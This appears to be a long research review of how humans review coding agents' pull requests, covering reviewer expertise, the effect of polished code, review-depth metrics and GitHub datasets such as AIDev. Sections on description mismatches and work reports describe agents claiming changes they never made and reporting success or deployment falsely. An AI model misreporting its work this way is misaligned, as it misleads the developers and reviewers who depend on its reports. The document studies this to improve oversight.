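The experiment can't show whether unseen code is harder to understand when an AI wrote it, because it did not compare unseen human code with unseen AI code on the same task. Developers' impressions may be a poor guide. One participant told Oertel and colleagues that human-written code was usually easier to follow, but the example they gave was the unseen solution, which a language model had also written.

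## Novice and expert reviewers compared

The evidence that more experienced reviewers catch more of an agent's mistakes is less clear than one might expect, partly because researchers use "experience" to mean at least three different things. Each kind of experience could help a reviewer in a different way with the online shop's voucher function, where a missing `return` lets expired vouchers through.

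| Kind of expertise | What it could tell a reviewer of the voucher function | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| General programming skill | That line 9 ends the function and line 11 doesn't | Quizzes, self-ratings, years of programming |
| Knowledge of the codebase | Whether the checkout page already turns away expired vouchers | Past contributions to the project |
| Experience with agents | Which mistakes the agent has made before | Self-ratings, how often or how long people have used AI |

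Experience, skill and familiarity with the codebase don't always go together. A developer with 20 years' experience knows nothing about the codebase on the first day of a new job. Years of work are also a poor measure of skill. In the fault-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people with higher coding proficiency did better, but those with more professional experience did slightly worse. Proficiency with language models made no significant difference in the main analysis. The experiment had only 35 participants, so it is weak evidence that long experience does any harm.

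### Equal code, unequal understanding

Balepur and colleagues tested students' general skill with 12 multiple-choice questions about web programming before the students built a browser game. Among students who had only a chatbot and so wrote most of the code themselves, those with higher scores built more accurate games. Among students with an agent, quiz scores made no detectable difference to accuracy, because nearly all of these students did well on the game. But in both groups, students with higher scores understood their code better.

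When students code a game themselves, gaps in their understanding tend to cause faults in it. With an agent, they can submit code they do not understand and it will usually work, so the finished game mostly reflects the agent's ability. The students' own understanding matters when the agent makes a mistake that somebody has to notice. A team leader who looked only at how well people's merged code worked would therefore struggle to tell which of them could review an agent's next change.

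The "experts" in this comparison were students with high quiz scores, not senior engineers, and nobody had to find faults. Some questions were about the purpose of a snippet. A student who knew web programming well could answer these without having studied the code more closely, though a reviewer could use the same knowledge on a diff. Skill was less helpful when students had to extend their games without the agent. Higher scorers did better at this if they had used the chatbot from the start, but not if they had begun with the agent.

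### The same AI-written code, judged by different people

Asking people of varied experience to judge the same faulty code is a more direct test. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues did this with AI-written assertions and found no evidence that experience, expertise in Python or use of language models predicted who judged the assertions correctly.

Expertise may still be useful despite that result. Most of the 86 participants had between one and ten years' experience and their average age was 27, so few were veterans. The functions were also short and self-contained, so nobody could benefit from knowing a codebase.

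Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and a follow-up suggests that several years of experience don't prevent this. Ten other programmers, nine with more than five years' experience, thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements and got seven of those 12 wrong, compared with four of the other 38. Intuition may not have caused the errors, because people may fall back on it when a problem is hard. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) also cites earlier work in which both novices and experts struggled to find errors in AI-written code.

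Experts can also fail to use what they know. Bappy and colleagues observed 14 professional developers, and none mentioned security in their first prompt, including people who had just described the relevant risks in an interview. The study also grouped developers by whether they had learned their trade before AI tools were common, adopted the tools mid-career or used them throughout. The group did not reliably predict how well someone handled security, but only two of the 14 caught an unstated problem, too few to compare three groups.

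More experienced programmers may be more sceptical of AI without being better at catching its errors. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), participants with three years of programming experience rated AI explanations of faults lower on all five measures than participants with one year did. The researchers attribute this to critical thinking that develops with experience, but the more experienced group could also have rated all explanations more harshly, whether good or bad.

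### Core and peripheral developers

Knowledge of a codebase is hard to recreate in a short experiment, so the best evidence comes from pull request records. Cynthia, Das and Roy (*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, 2026) analysed 9,427 agent-authored pull requests from GitHub, with data up to August 2025. They scored each developer by the share of a project's closed pull requests that the person had written or reviewed, then classed roughly the top fifth as core developers and the rest as peripheral. An excellent programmer who had contributed little to the project would therefore count as peripheral.

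| | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Median review comments per pull request | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Comments about code that works wrongly | 24.9% | 18.3% |
| Comments about how easy the code is to maintain | 52.8% | 59.3% |
| Accepted pull requests that a developer modified first | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any automated checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Core developers commented more than peripheral developers, though the effect was small. Only 1,501 of the 6,819 accepted pull requests had any review comments. Both groups wrote mostly about maintainability, and the overall difference in topics was not statistically significant. Core developers often proposed a different solution, as in "Use GetIncludedPlatforms instead of GetAllPlatforms", which requires knowing that the project has both. Peripheral developers more often commented on how the code was organised. In the sample of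 340 comments the researchers classified, no peripheral developer raised a problem with timing or with handling resources such as memory and files.

The figures for automated checks cover only cases where the same person gave the agent the task and merged the result, so they describe how developers treat their own agents' work. One peripheral developer told Copilot several times that its tests were failing, then accepted the change with two checks still failing. A core developer on another project corrected the formatting and tidied Copilot's tests until everything passed.

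Familiarity with the code may not explain these differences. The 1,701 developers worked across 1,391 repositories, so the study mostly compares people on different projects, some of which may not run automated checks. Core developers also gave agents more testing and documentation work, while peripheral developers spread their requests evenly across testing, documentation, bug fixes and new features. Nobody knows how many faults the changes contained, so the extra comments don't show that core developers found a larger share of them.

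### Beginners who cannot check the code

Beginners may not know enough to judge the code at all. *The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this, tracked the eyes of 21 students in a first programming course as they wrote a short program with Copilot and ChatGPT. The program had to report whether a user typed more positive or more negative numbers.

Twenty of the 21 students finished within the 35 minutes allowed, but ten had serious difficulties, such as solving the wrong problem. These ten accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 24.5% for the other 11. One of the ten copied a loop from ChatGPT, asked the researcher "How does a loop stop?" and later passed every test.

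Three students accepted a high share of suggestions, about 30%, yet had no difficulties, and the suggestions they accepted were exactly what they needed. Prather and colleagues think the successful students recognised bad suggestions more quickly than the others did. They call this "negative expertise", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for knowing what doesn't work.

AI also seems to have hidden the struggling students' difficulties from them. In an earlier study that used the same problem without AI, 11 of 31 students failed to finish and knew it. With AI, nine of the ten students who struggled still finished, and most seemed to think they understood more than they did.

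*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) reports similar problems over a longer project. It draws on 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden, who worked in teams on an app for eight weeks. Some students added AI code that they couldn't explain and got stuck when they later had to change it. Others showed a chatbot only a fragment of the project, then didn't know how to adapt its answer to the rest. Relying on AI also replaced some of the reading and debugging they would have learned from. Students with gaps in their knowledge often didn't notice that the AI's code was wrong until the program ran.

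Ahmad points out that students turn to AI because they lack the knowledge they would need to check its answers. Telling them to verify the code is not enough if they can't recognise a mistake. Some students avoided the problem by asking the AI for explanations, and one rewrote the AI's code and made sure to understand it before using it.

Ahmad doesn't count how many students followed each of these patterns or compare the students with experienced developers. The diaries probably understate the problem, because students couldn't write about errors they never discovered.

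### Researchers who write code

Many scientists have little training in software, but their deep knowledge of their subject gives them another way to check code, by asking whether its results make sense. At the online shop, a manager who can't read Python could still find the voucher bug by trying an expired voucher at the checkout, though trying a valid one wouldn't reveal it.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) classified 506 written accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly of researchers at American universities. Each person described one task they had done with AI and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. Of these accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 22.5% inspecting its output and 19.4% reading the code. Only 2.8% mentioned automated tests, and 2.0% a review by another person.

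Some of the informal checks were good. One person made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the code on them, and another looked for asymmetry in a matrix (a grid of numbers) that should have been symmetric. The right check depends on the task. Looking at a chart is enough to confirm that its colours have changed, but code that merges two sets of data can run without errors and still merge them wrongly.

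Researchers with more programming experience did not report more checks or noticeably different ones, but they were more confident in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. People with less than about four years' experience tended to be more confident in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience tended to be more confident in themselves. Confidence in evaluating the output was not reliably related to which checks people reported or how many, but it rose with their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task.

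The experienced researchers were not necessarily overconfident, since an expert may learn more than a novice from the same glance at a result, and nobody tested whether the code was right. But even an experienced reviewer's assurance that the code is fine is weak evidence of a thorough check. The respondents' accounts were brief and probably left out some checks. Most respondents used ChatGPT, and their habits may differ with agents that run and test their own code.

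### Whether reviewing builds skill or delegation erodes it

Nobody appears to have measured how well the same developers find faults before and after months of reviewing agents' code. The closest parallel may come from medicine, where doctors also look for problems that are easy to miss. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study of doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After AI assistance was introduced, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to the drop.

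How people use AI seems to affect how well they learn. In an experiment with secondary school mathematics students, also cited by Yao, access to ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades in exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades.

Yao's study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI and instead looked for signs of it in practice records, namely more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Users who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, roughly 6% of the average gain.

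The association was smaller and not significant among people who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of those contests, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that such people use AI to practise more effectively, while others use it in place of practice. The data can't confirm this, and contest programmers solve puzzles rather than review colleagues' changes.

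The evidence that reviewing builds skill is weaker. Pădurean and colleagues planted bugs in AI-generated code for students to repair, which is sensible practice for a reviewer. But they studied how the students responded and what the students felt they had learned, not whether the students later missed fewer bugs.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that junior staff have the most to lose, because agents are likely to take over the routine tasks that would have taught them to judge harder work. It proposes deliberately giving people some of these tasks, even if this is slightly less efficient, and having agents help less as juniors improve. No trial has yet shown whether this would produce better reviewers. Balepur's results suggest that understanding comes mainly from writing code. If so, juniors would need to write code as well as read agents' diffs.

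## How polished code and confident summaries affect reviewers

The online shop's voucher function gives customers the discount on expired vouchers, even though the code looks carefully written. Its name fits its purpose, a short note explains it, and it logs helpful warnings.

Clear names, full comments and a well-written description take a human author time, and an author who takes that care has probably been careful with the logic too. A reviewer might reasonably check such code a little less closely. A coding agent produces the same polish with almost no extra effort, whether or not the code is right. If all of an agent's changes are equally tidy, reviewers can't use tidiness to tell the good ones from the bad, but they may still check less closely because of it.

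Polish may affect how much checking a reader thinks the code needs, whereas misleading beacons affect what the reader thinks the code does.

Before AI agents, reviewers could learn something from whether a pull request had a description. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests from data that ended in 2019. Descriptions were more common in mature projects and for complex changes, which suggests that people wrote them when they were most useful. Earlier research that the paper cites found that 34% of pull requests had no description. The 64 developers surveyed for the paper valued explanations of a change's purpose and code, but a statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted was the element that best predicted acceptance.

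### The same code with different presentation

The claim that polish makes reviewers miss faults rests on indirect evidence. No published experiment appears to have tested it directly by giving reviewers the same faulty change in a polished and a plain version and counting how many find the fault in each.

The closest experiment, reported in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), varied whether AI-written code had comments. Each of 173 programmers attempted a JavaScript puzzle alone, then received a ChatGPT solution with or without comments and could revise their own answer. The researchers measured how closely the final code resembled ChatGPT's, ignoring comments. Programmers who received comments adopted more of the AI's code (p = 0.027), whatever their expertise.

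Li and colleagues suggest that comments helped novices understand the code, while experts may have taken them as a sign of quality. Only in the second explanation does polish affect how reviewers judge the code, and the experiment can't separate the two. All the solutions were correct, so adopting more of the code wasn't a mistake. The researchers also generated the commented and uncommented versions separately, so the code itself may have differed. They cite an earlier study by Börstler and Paech in which comments made code seem more readable even when the comments were poor.

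In an experiment by Butler and colleagues, engineers rated the same code as less readable and less secure when a label described its author as junior. Good presentation might improve ratings by making the author seem more competent, but the experiment didn't test that. The label didn't change how many comments the engineers left, so reviewers who think better of code won't necessarily raise fewer objections to it.

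*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted or rejected a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Developers may be more inclined to accept a plausible suggestion when it is hard to check.

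### Descriptions that do not match the code

A fluent description can mislead a reviewer more directly if it is wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches between description and code in 23,247 pull requests from the AIDev dataset. They scored each description from 0 to 1 based on whether its length suited the amount of code changed (30% of the score), whether the agent had changed the types of file the description mentioned (40%), and whether the wording suited the type of task (30%). They treated any score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch.

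By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin, another coding agent. The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. Of these, 45.4% listed changes that the agent had not made ("phantom changes"), 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained generic or placeholder text.

The 1.7% figure covers fairly crude mismatches. Suppose the agent described the voucher function as "Adds discount vouchers and rejects expired ones". Half of that is false, but the description could still score well because its length is reasonable and its wording suits a new feature. In a sample of 600 pull requests labelled by hand by two researchers, the score identified only 54.8% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were not clear mismatches.

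Developers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the rest. The gap remained significant after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. The gap suggests that developers notice some mismatches, or other problems that tend to come with them.

Copilot accounts for much of the gap, since developers accepted only eight of its 234 mismatched pull requests. Some of the 234 may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", and a developer can close such a pull request without comparing its description with any code. For the other four agents combined, acceptance rates calculated from the published figures are about 62% with a serious mismatch and 82% without one.

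Among merged pull requests, the mismatched ones took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Much of the extra time may have been waiting, since mismatched pull requests received slightly fewer reviews and comments on average.

None of this shows how many mismatches reviewers miss. Developers merged 115 of the 406 pull requests, but some may have noticed that the description was wrong and merged the change because the code was good. Others may have rejected a change for an unrelated reason without noticing the mismatch. The comparison group, where developers accepted 80% of pull requests, includes the mismatches that the score failed to identify. These are probably the hardest for a person to spot too. Many of the pull requests may also have had no reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-authored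 pull requests in popular repositories, though somebody may have read them without leaving a comment.

### False claims in agents' work reports

The developer who directed the agent usually sees a different summary, the report the agent writes when it finishes a piece of work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares such reports from SWE-chat sessions with the records of what the agents did. It calls a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or don't support it.

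They first examined 339 claims that a developer had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims belonged to more than one category:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
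| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the check covered an older version |

Many of these reports also described real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. Another agent repaired a plugin, tested it with a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt. A reader who saw the passing tests would have had good reason to believe either report.

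Developers had already objected to these claims, so the claims can't be used to estimate how common such claims are overall. Yang and colleagues therefore took a separate random sample of 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2%). Fifty-seven reports had three or more. The rate is far higher than Gong's 1.7%, probably because Yang and colleagues checked individual claims against detailed records instead of scoring how well a description fit overall. A report can give the wrong number of files and still accompany good code, so the rate doesn't mean that 37% of the work was bad.

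The sample shows how often the reports were wrong, but not how often developers believed them. In several of the challenged cases, the user found the problem by running the software. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, though the median time was 5.6 minutes. A colleague who sees only the pull request may have more trouble noticing a wrong report, because the diff doesn't show which version the agent tested or what the test printed.

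Even with the full records, false claims are easy to overlook. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, to find unfaithful claims in the reports, it flagged 59.7% of those the researchers had identified. A detector that was built on the same model and used the four categories as a guide flagged 87.0%.

### Explanations that raise trust

More detailed explanations might protect reviewers from false summaries by giving them something to check. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, using an AI that reviewed code instead of writing it. Their 34 participants decided whether to accept nine real changes to simple Python programs, with a recommendation from GPT-4o on each.

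Every participant used three versions of the tool. One gave only the recommendation to accept or reject. Another added a list of comments, which averaged 320 words. The third had the same comments, highlighted parts of the code, and showed a detailed explanation when the participant pointed at a highlight.

| What the AI provided | Average trust (out of 5) | Decisions that matched the AI's | Average time per change |
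|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% | 164 s |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89.2% | 148 s |
| Recommendation, comments and inline explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% | 166 s |

Participants trusted the tool significantly more with inline explanations, and followed it significantly more often with comments, than they did with the bare recommendation. The differences between comments alone and comments with inline explanations were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither were the differences in time.

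The experiment provides better evidence about confidence than about judgement. The AI's recommendation always matched what the original project had decided, so anyone who agreed with it counted as correct. By that standard, participants did best with comments alone, although they reported the most trust when they also had inline explanations. Because the AI made no wrong recommendations, the experiment can't show whether explanations would have helped people reject one or made them more likely to accept it.

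Participants also rated the tool's reliability differently across the three versions, even though its recommendations were equally accurate in all of them, so their trust was not calibrated to its accuracy. This did no harm because the tool was always right, but the same explanations might also raise trust in a tool that is often wrong.

Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations also give people more to disagree with. All the written answers that questioned the AI's reasoning came from people who had inline explanations. One participant did not follow the AI's recommendation because the reasoning seemed to contradict it. Reviewers should apply this kind of scrutiny, but in this experiment the participant's decision counted as a mistake. A programming error paired some code changes with certain tool versions more often than with others, so differences between the changes may have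 affected the results.

An eye-tracking experiment on hospital staffing suggests that people may read an explanation instead of checking the work. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that participants given an explanation looked more at it and less at the shift plan they had to judge. But they did not accept the AI's advice significantly more often or feel significantly more confident. If reviewers treat an agent's summary the same way, they may spend time on it that they would otherwise spend on the diff.

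### Duplicated code that looks fine in a diff

Some flaws are hard to see however closely a reviewer reads the diff. For example, the voucher function adds up the basket in lines 3 to 5. If the shop already has a function that does this, the agent should have used it, because someone who later changes how the shop calculates totals could miss the second copy. A reviewer who didn't know about the existing function would see no sign of the duplication in the new lines.

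In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agents' pull requests repeated existing functionality more than people's did. They studied 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project, and used a language model to compare the meaning of each new function with that of every existing one. Each pull request's score was the similarity of its closest match. Agents averaged 0.287 and people 0.153, although both groups added similar amounts of code of similar complexity.

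The researchers then used an automatic classifier to detect emotions in review comments from a larger set of Python projects. Most comments were neutral. Reviewers expressed less anger and disgust, but more joy and sadness, when reviewing agents' pull requests than when reviewing people's. Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers miss redundancy in AI code because the code looks plausible.

That may be true, but their data can't establish it. They did not check whether reviewers noticed the duplicated functions or whether comments were friendlier on the pull requests with the most duplication. The redundancy scores come from one project, while the emotion data come from many. Reviewers may stay calm because they see little point in getting angry with a machine, and they can still calmly ask for duplicated code to be removed.

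*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a later study, looked at how often reviewers direct an author to code outside the change, which is closer to a measure of detection. If agents see less of a large codebase than people do, reviewers should have to do this more for agents as the codebase grows. The study found only weak support for that prediction, and the support depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Reviewers also pointed to outside code more often in larger codebases when people had written the changes.

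### What reviewers say they rely on

Many reviewers say they already discount polish when they know an AI wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and asked each one matched questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI. Most had reviewed more than 20 of the AI-generated ones.

| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
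|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Trust depends on how well the author (or the person who prompted the AI) knows that part of the system | 72.5% | 44.1% |
| Trust depends on the size of the change | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what usually justifies approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases is what usually justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
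| Would block approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents' most common reason for trusting a human author was the author's track record, which 77.9% selected. For AI-authored changes, 57.5% selected the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, but only 32.3% selected the tool's reputation, so respondents were evidently still looking for a person to trust. Unclear ownership would make 29.3% stop reviewing an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one.

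Respondents also spent less of their review time on the descriptions of AI-authored changes. Among eight review activities ranked by time spent, understanding the intent from the description fell on average from about third to fourth place, while running the code rose from sixth to fifth. More respondents said they would run or inspect the tests for AI-authored changes, but fewer would approve one based on tests alone. These answers are compatible because an agent's tests may repeat the mistake in its code.

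Rahman and colleagues asked what made AI-authored changes harder to approve, and 158 people described difficulties. Of these, 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as business rules or existing code. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

If reviewers act on these answers, a fluent summary should do little to make them less careful. But the survey recorded only what people said they do, and asking about the two kinds of change side by side may have encouraged them to report a contrast. The engineers in Butler's study did not rate code lower when it had an AI label, though the label covered only code written with some help from AI. Someone who distrusts AI code in general may still find a particular change convincing, especially if it is tidy and its tests pass.

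## Measuring review depth in pull request records

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers said they trusted AI-authored changes less than human ones. Pull request records show part of what reviewers do in everyday work, and they cover far more changes than a survey or experiment could. But they include only activity on GitHub, so researchers have to use comments, decisions and timestamps to infer how closely someone read a change.

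### The usual measures

| Measure | What researchers count | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per changed line | Review comments divided by lines added and deleted, often given per 1,000 lines | One remark on a tiny change gives a high rate |
| Review latency | Time from opening to a review | It includes waiting |
| Review rounds | Reviews, or cycles of review and revision, before the decision | Worse code needs more rounds |
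| Change-request rate | Share of pull requests on which a reviewer formally asks for changes | It depends on how many faults there were |
| Share merged with no human review | Merged pull requests on which no person left a review | People may have read the code silently |
| Share reviewed independently | Pull requests that someone other than the author reviewed | It depends on who counts as the author |

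Counting comments per 1,000 lines can rate a cursory review of a small change above a careful review of a large one. Suppose the online shop's 13-line voucher function is a whole pull request, and a colleague writes only "Looks good". That review has a rate of 77 comments per 1,000 lines, while a review that raises three careful objections to a 600-line change has a rate of 5.

The comment rate can also fall when reviewers read as carefully as before. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. Reviewers may have become less thorough, or more of the new lines may have been tests and documentation that need little comment.

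A change-request rate has a similar problem. If reviewers request changes on 5% of an agent's pull requests, they may have missed most of the faults, or only 5% of the pull requests may have had faults worth fixing.

Researchers also define latency differently: some measure the time to the first human review, and others the time until the pull request closes. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, uses time to closure but avoids calling it decision time, because bots merge or close some pull requests and the records don't show which ones. Longer latency can accompany less commenting, as *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found among people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code.

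### A one-sided speed test

The time between a pull request's opening and its approval limits how much the reviewer can have read. A reviewer who reads v lines a minute and approves after t minutes can have read at most v × t lines. Reading all L changed lines in that time would require an average rate of at least L/t lines a minute.

For example, a colleague at the shop might approve a 600-line change four minutes after it opens:

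```
lowest rate for reading everything:    600 / 4 = 150 lines a minute
most lines read at 10 lines a minute:  10 × 4  = 40 lines out of 600
```

Ten lines a minute is an assumed pace for careful reading. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, people looked at each line of a 25-line segment with an AI label for about 1.6 seconds on average, or 37 lines a minute. Even at that pace, the colleague could have looked at only about a quarter of the change.

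A slow approval doesn't show how closely the reviewer read the code. If the colleague approves the same change after two days, reading all of it in that time would require only about 0.2 lines a minute, which anyone could manage. The colleague may have studied the code for an hour, or ignored the request for two days and then clicked "Approve" without opening a file.

A fast approval can be reasonable, because the reviewer may have read the code before the pull request opened. A developer who watched the agent's session, for example, may have seen every edit as it happened. Some changes also need little reading, such as a file that a tool generated or a variable renamed in 300 places.

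Repeat approvals are another source of false alarms. At the startup Bashi AI, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals in less than three weeks because the branches had changed since they were approved, according to Manji. In 29 of these cases, the new commit only updated the branch from main. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero" effort. It is therefore safer to measure the time from the opening of the pull request to the reviewer's first approval than the time from the latest commit to the last approval.

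### What AIDev contains

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) up to 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). It includes comments, reviews and event histories for only 33,596 of these pull requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark). Some papers use an earlier release with 456,535 pull requests, which *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced, so reported totals for AIDev vary.

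Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests in the subset. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 8,913 of them, more than a quarter, came from one repository, and that half came from 22 repositories. The median repository supplied two. A percentage for the whole subset therefore mostly describes one agent and a few busy projects, in a period before today's agents existed.

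Russo found that 57.7% of agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. That can be enough time to read a small change. The median Codex pull request changed 63 lines, which takes about six minutes to read at ten lines a minute. Merges within two minutes are more suspicious. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 9.6% of agents' pull requests and 2.9% of people's were merged that quickly with no recorded review or comment.

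Even in these merges, developers may have checked the agent's code before it reached GitHub. Project owners or members launched 43.8% of the agents' pull requests but wrote only 27.8% of the human ones, and they often have the right to merge their own work.

Closing time and the number of comments also depend heavily on the repository. After accounting for the agent, the type of task, the size of the change and several features of the project, Russo found that about two-fifths of the variation in closing time and about three-fifths of the variation in the number of comments lay between repositories. If an agent is popular in projects that comment heavily on all pull requests, its code will appear to get close scrutiny. Comparisons between agents and people are therefore more convincing when both worked in the same repositories.

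### Who counts as a reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues used a different dataset, with more than two and a half million pull requests from 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. They sorted merged pull requests by which people had taken part in the review thread, then averaged the results across projects:

| People who took part | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
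| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agents' pull requests were nearly as likely as people's to get some human attention, but much more of it came from the developer who had invoked the agent. If that developer counts as the author, 25.4% of agents' pull requests and 48.0% of people's got independent review (the last two rows). If the agent counts as the author, its developer is a separate reviewer and the agents' share rises to 65.5%. Depending on the definition, agents' code therefore got either about half as much independent review as human code or considerably more.

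The better definition depends on what the review is for. A team that wants to guard against misunderstandings in the prompt should count only people other than the developer who directed the agent, because that developer may share the misunderstandings. A team that wants to know whether anyone examined code they hadn't written can reasonably count that developer too.

Neither definition establishes that anyone read the code. The categories record who took part in the thread, and a developer can take part by writing "merging now".

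Other measurement choices also affect the results. One analysis by Agarwal and colleagues included only reviewed pull requests, grouped by project and month. In about half of these project-months, no agent-authored pull request had been reviewed only by its author. The averages also cover a period when the share of agents' pull requests with no human review was falling.

Merge times and review comments suggest that developers review agents' work less closely than people's. By early 2026, the median time to merge was two to three hours for agents' pull requests and about eight hours for people's. Agents' pull requests were also more likely to have no review comments (50.2% against 37.9%) and less likely to have more than 20 comments per 1,000 changed lines (27.8% against 34.5%).

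Skipping review for some agent-written changes may be sensible prioritising. In projects that merged some work without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests skipped review, as did 41% of their refactoring changes (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the shares were between 8% and 14%. Agarwal and colleagues think that projects choose which agent-written changes to review according to risk. But reviewers may later rely on agent-written tests that nobody has checked.

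### Bot comments and instructions to agents

Comment counts are hard to interpret because much of the discussion on GitHub now comes from AI reviewers, and people also use comments to give agents instructions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* separated these kinds of comment when it compared 9,616 agent-authored and 5,574 human-authored pull requests in the same repositories. This is the study that found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in AIDev's subset.

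A person took part visibly in almost the same share of each, 30.1% for agents and 30.8% for people. But dividing the study's comment totals by the number of pull requests shows that the ranking depends on which comments count:

| Comments per pull request | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.40 | 1.79 |
| Comments by people | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Comments by people, without commands to agents and other tools | 0.43 | 0.74 |

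Agents' pull requests receive more comments in total than people's, but the extra comments come from AI reviewers, which wrote 72% of the comments on agents' pull requests and 56% of those on people's. About 26% of the comments people wrote on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those they wrote on human-authored pull requests.

The researchers identified instructions by looking for an agent's name together with a verb such as "fix", "run" or "update". This method matched a manual check 96.5% of the time, but it doesn't separate careful reviewers from careless ones. "@copilot fix the expired voucher check, it still gives the discount" would count as an instruction, although only someone who understood the code could have written it, while "LGTM" ("looks good to me") would count as ordinary human review. The researchers also counted approvals without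 a comment as no review, because they couldn't tell which approvers had read the code.

AI reviewers' comments are a poor substitute for human ones in these counts. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) analysed AIDev data and found that projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. For most of the closed pull requests in the AI-only group, no more than 30% of the feedback counted as useful. Pull requests that no person takes an interest in may be abandoned, so the gap in merge rates doesn't show that AI reviewers are stricter.

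### Differences between agents

Records also suggest that reviewers treat some agents' work very differently from others'. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports that, among AIDev pull requests with review records, those from Copilot averaged 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 change requests, the most of the five agents. Pull requests from Codex and Devin typically had one or two quick human reviews. Those from Claude Code waited longest for their first human review, a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents.

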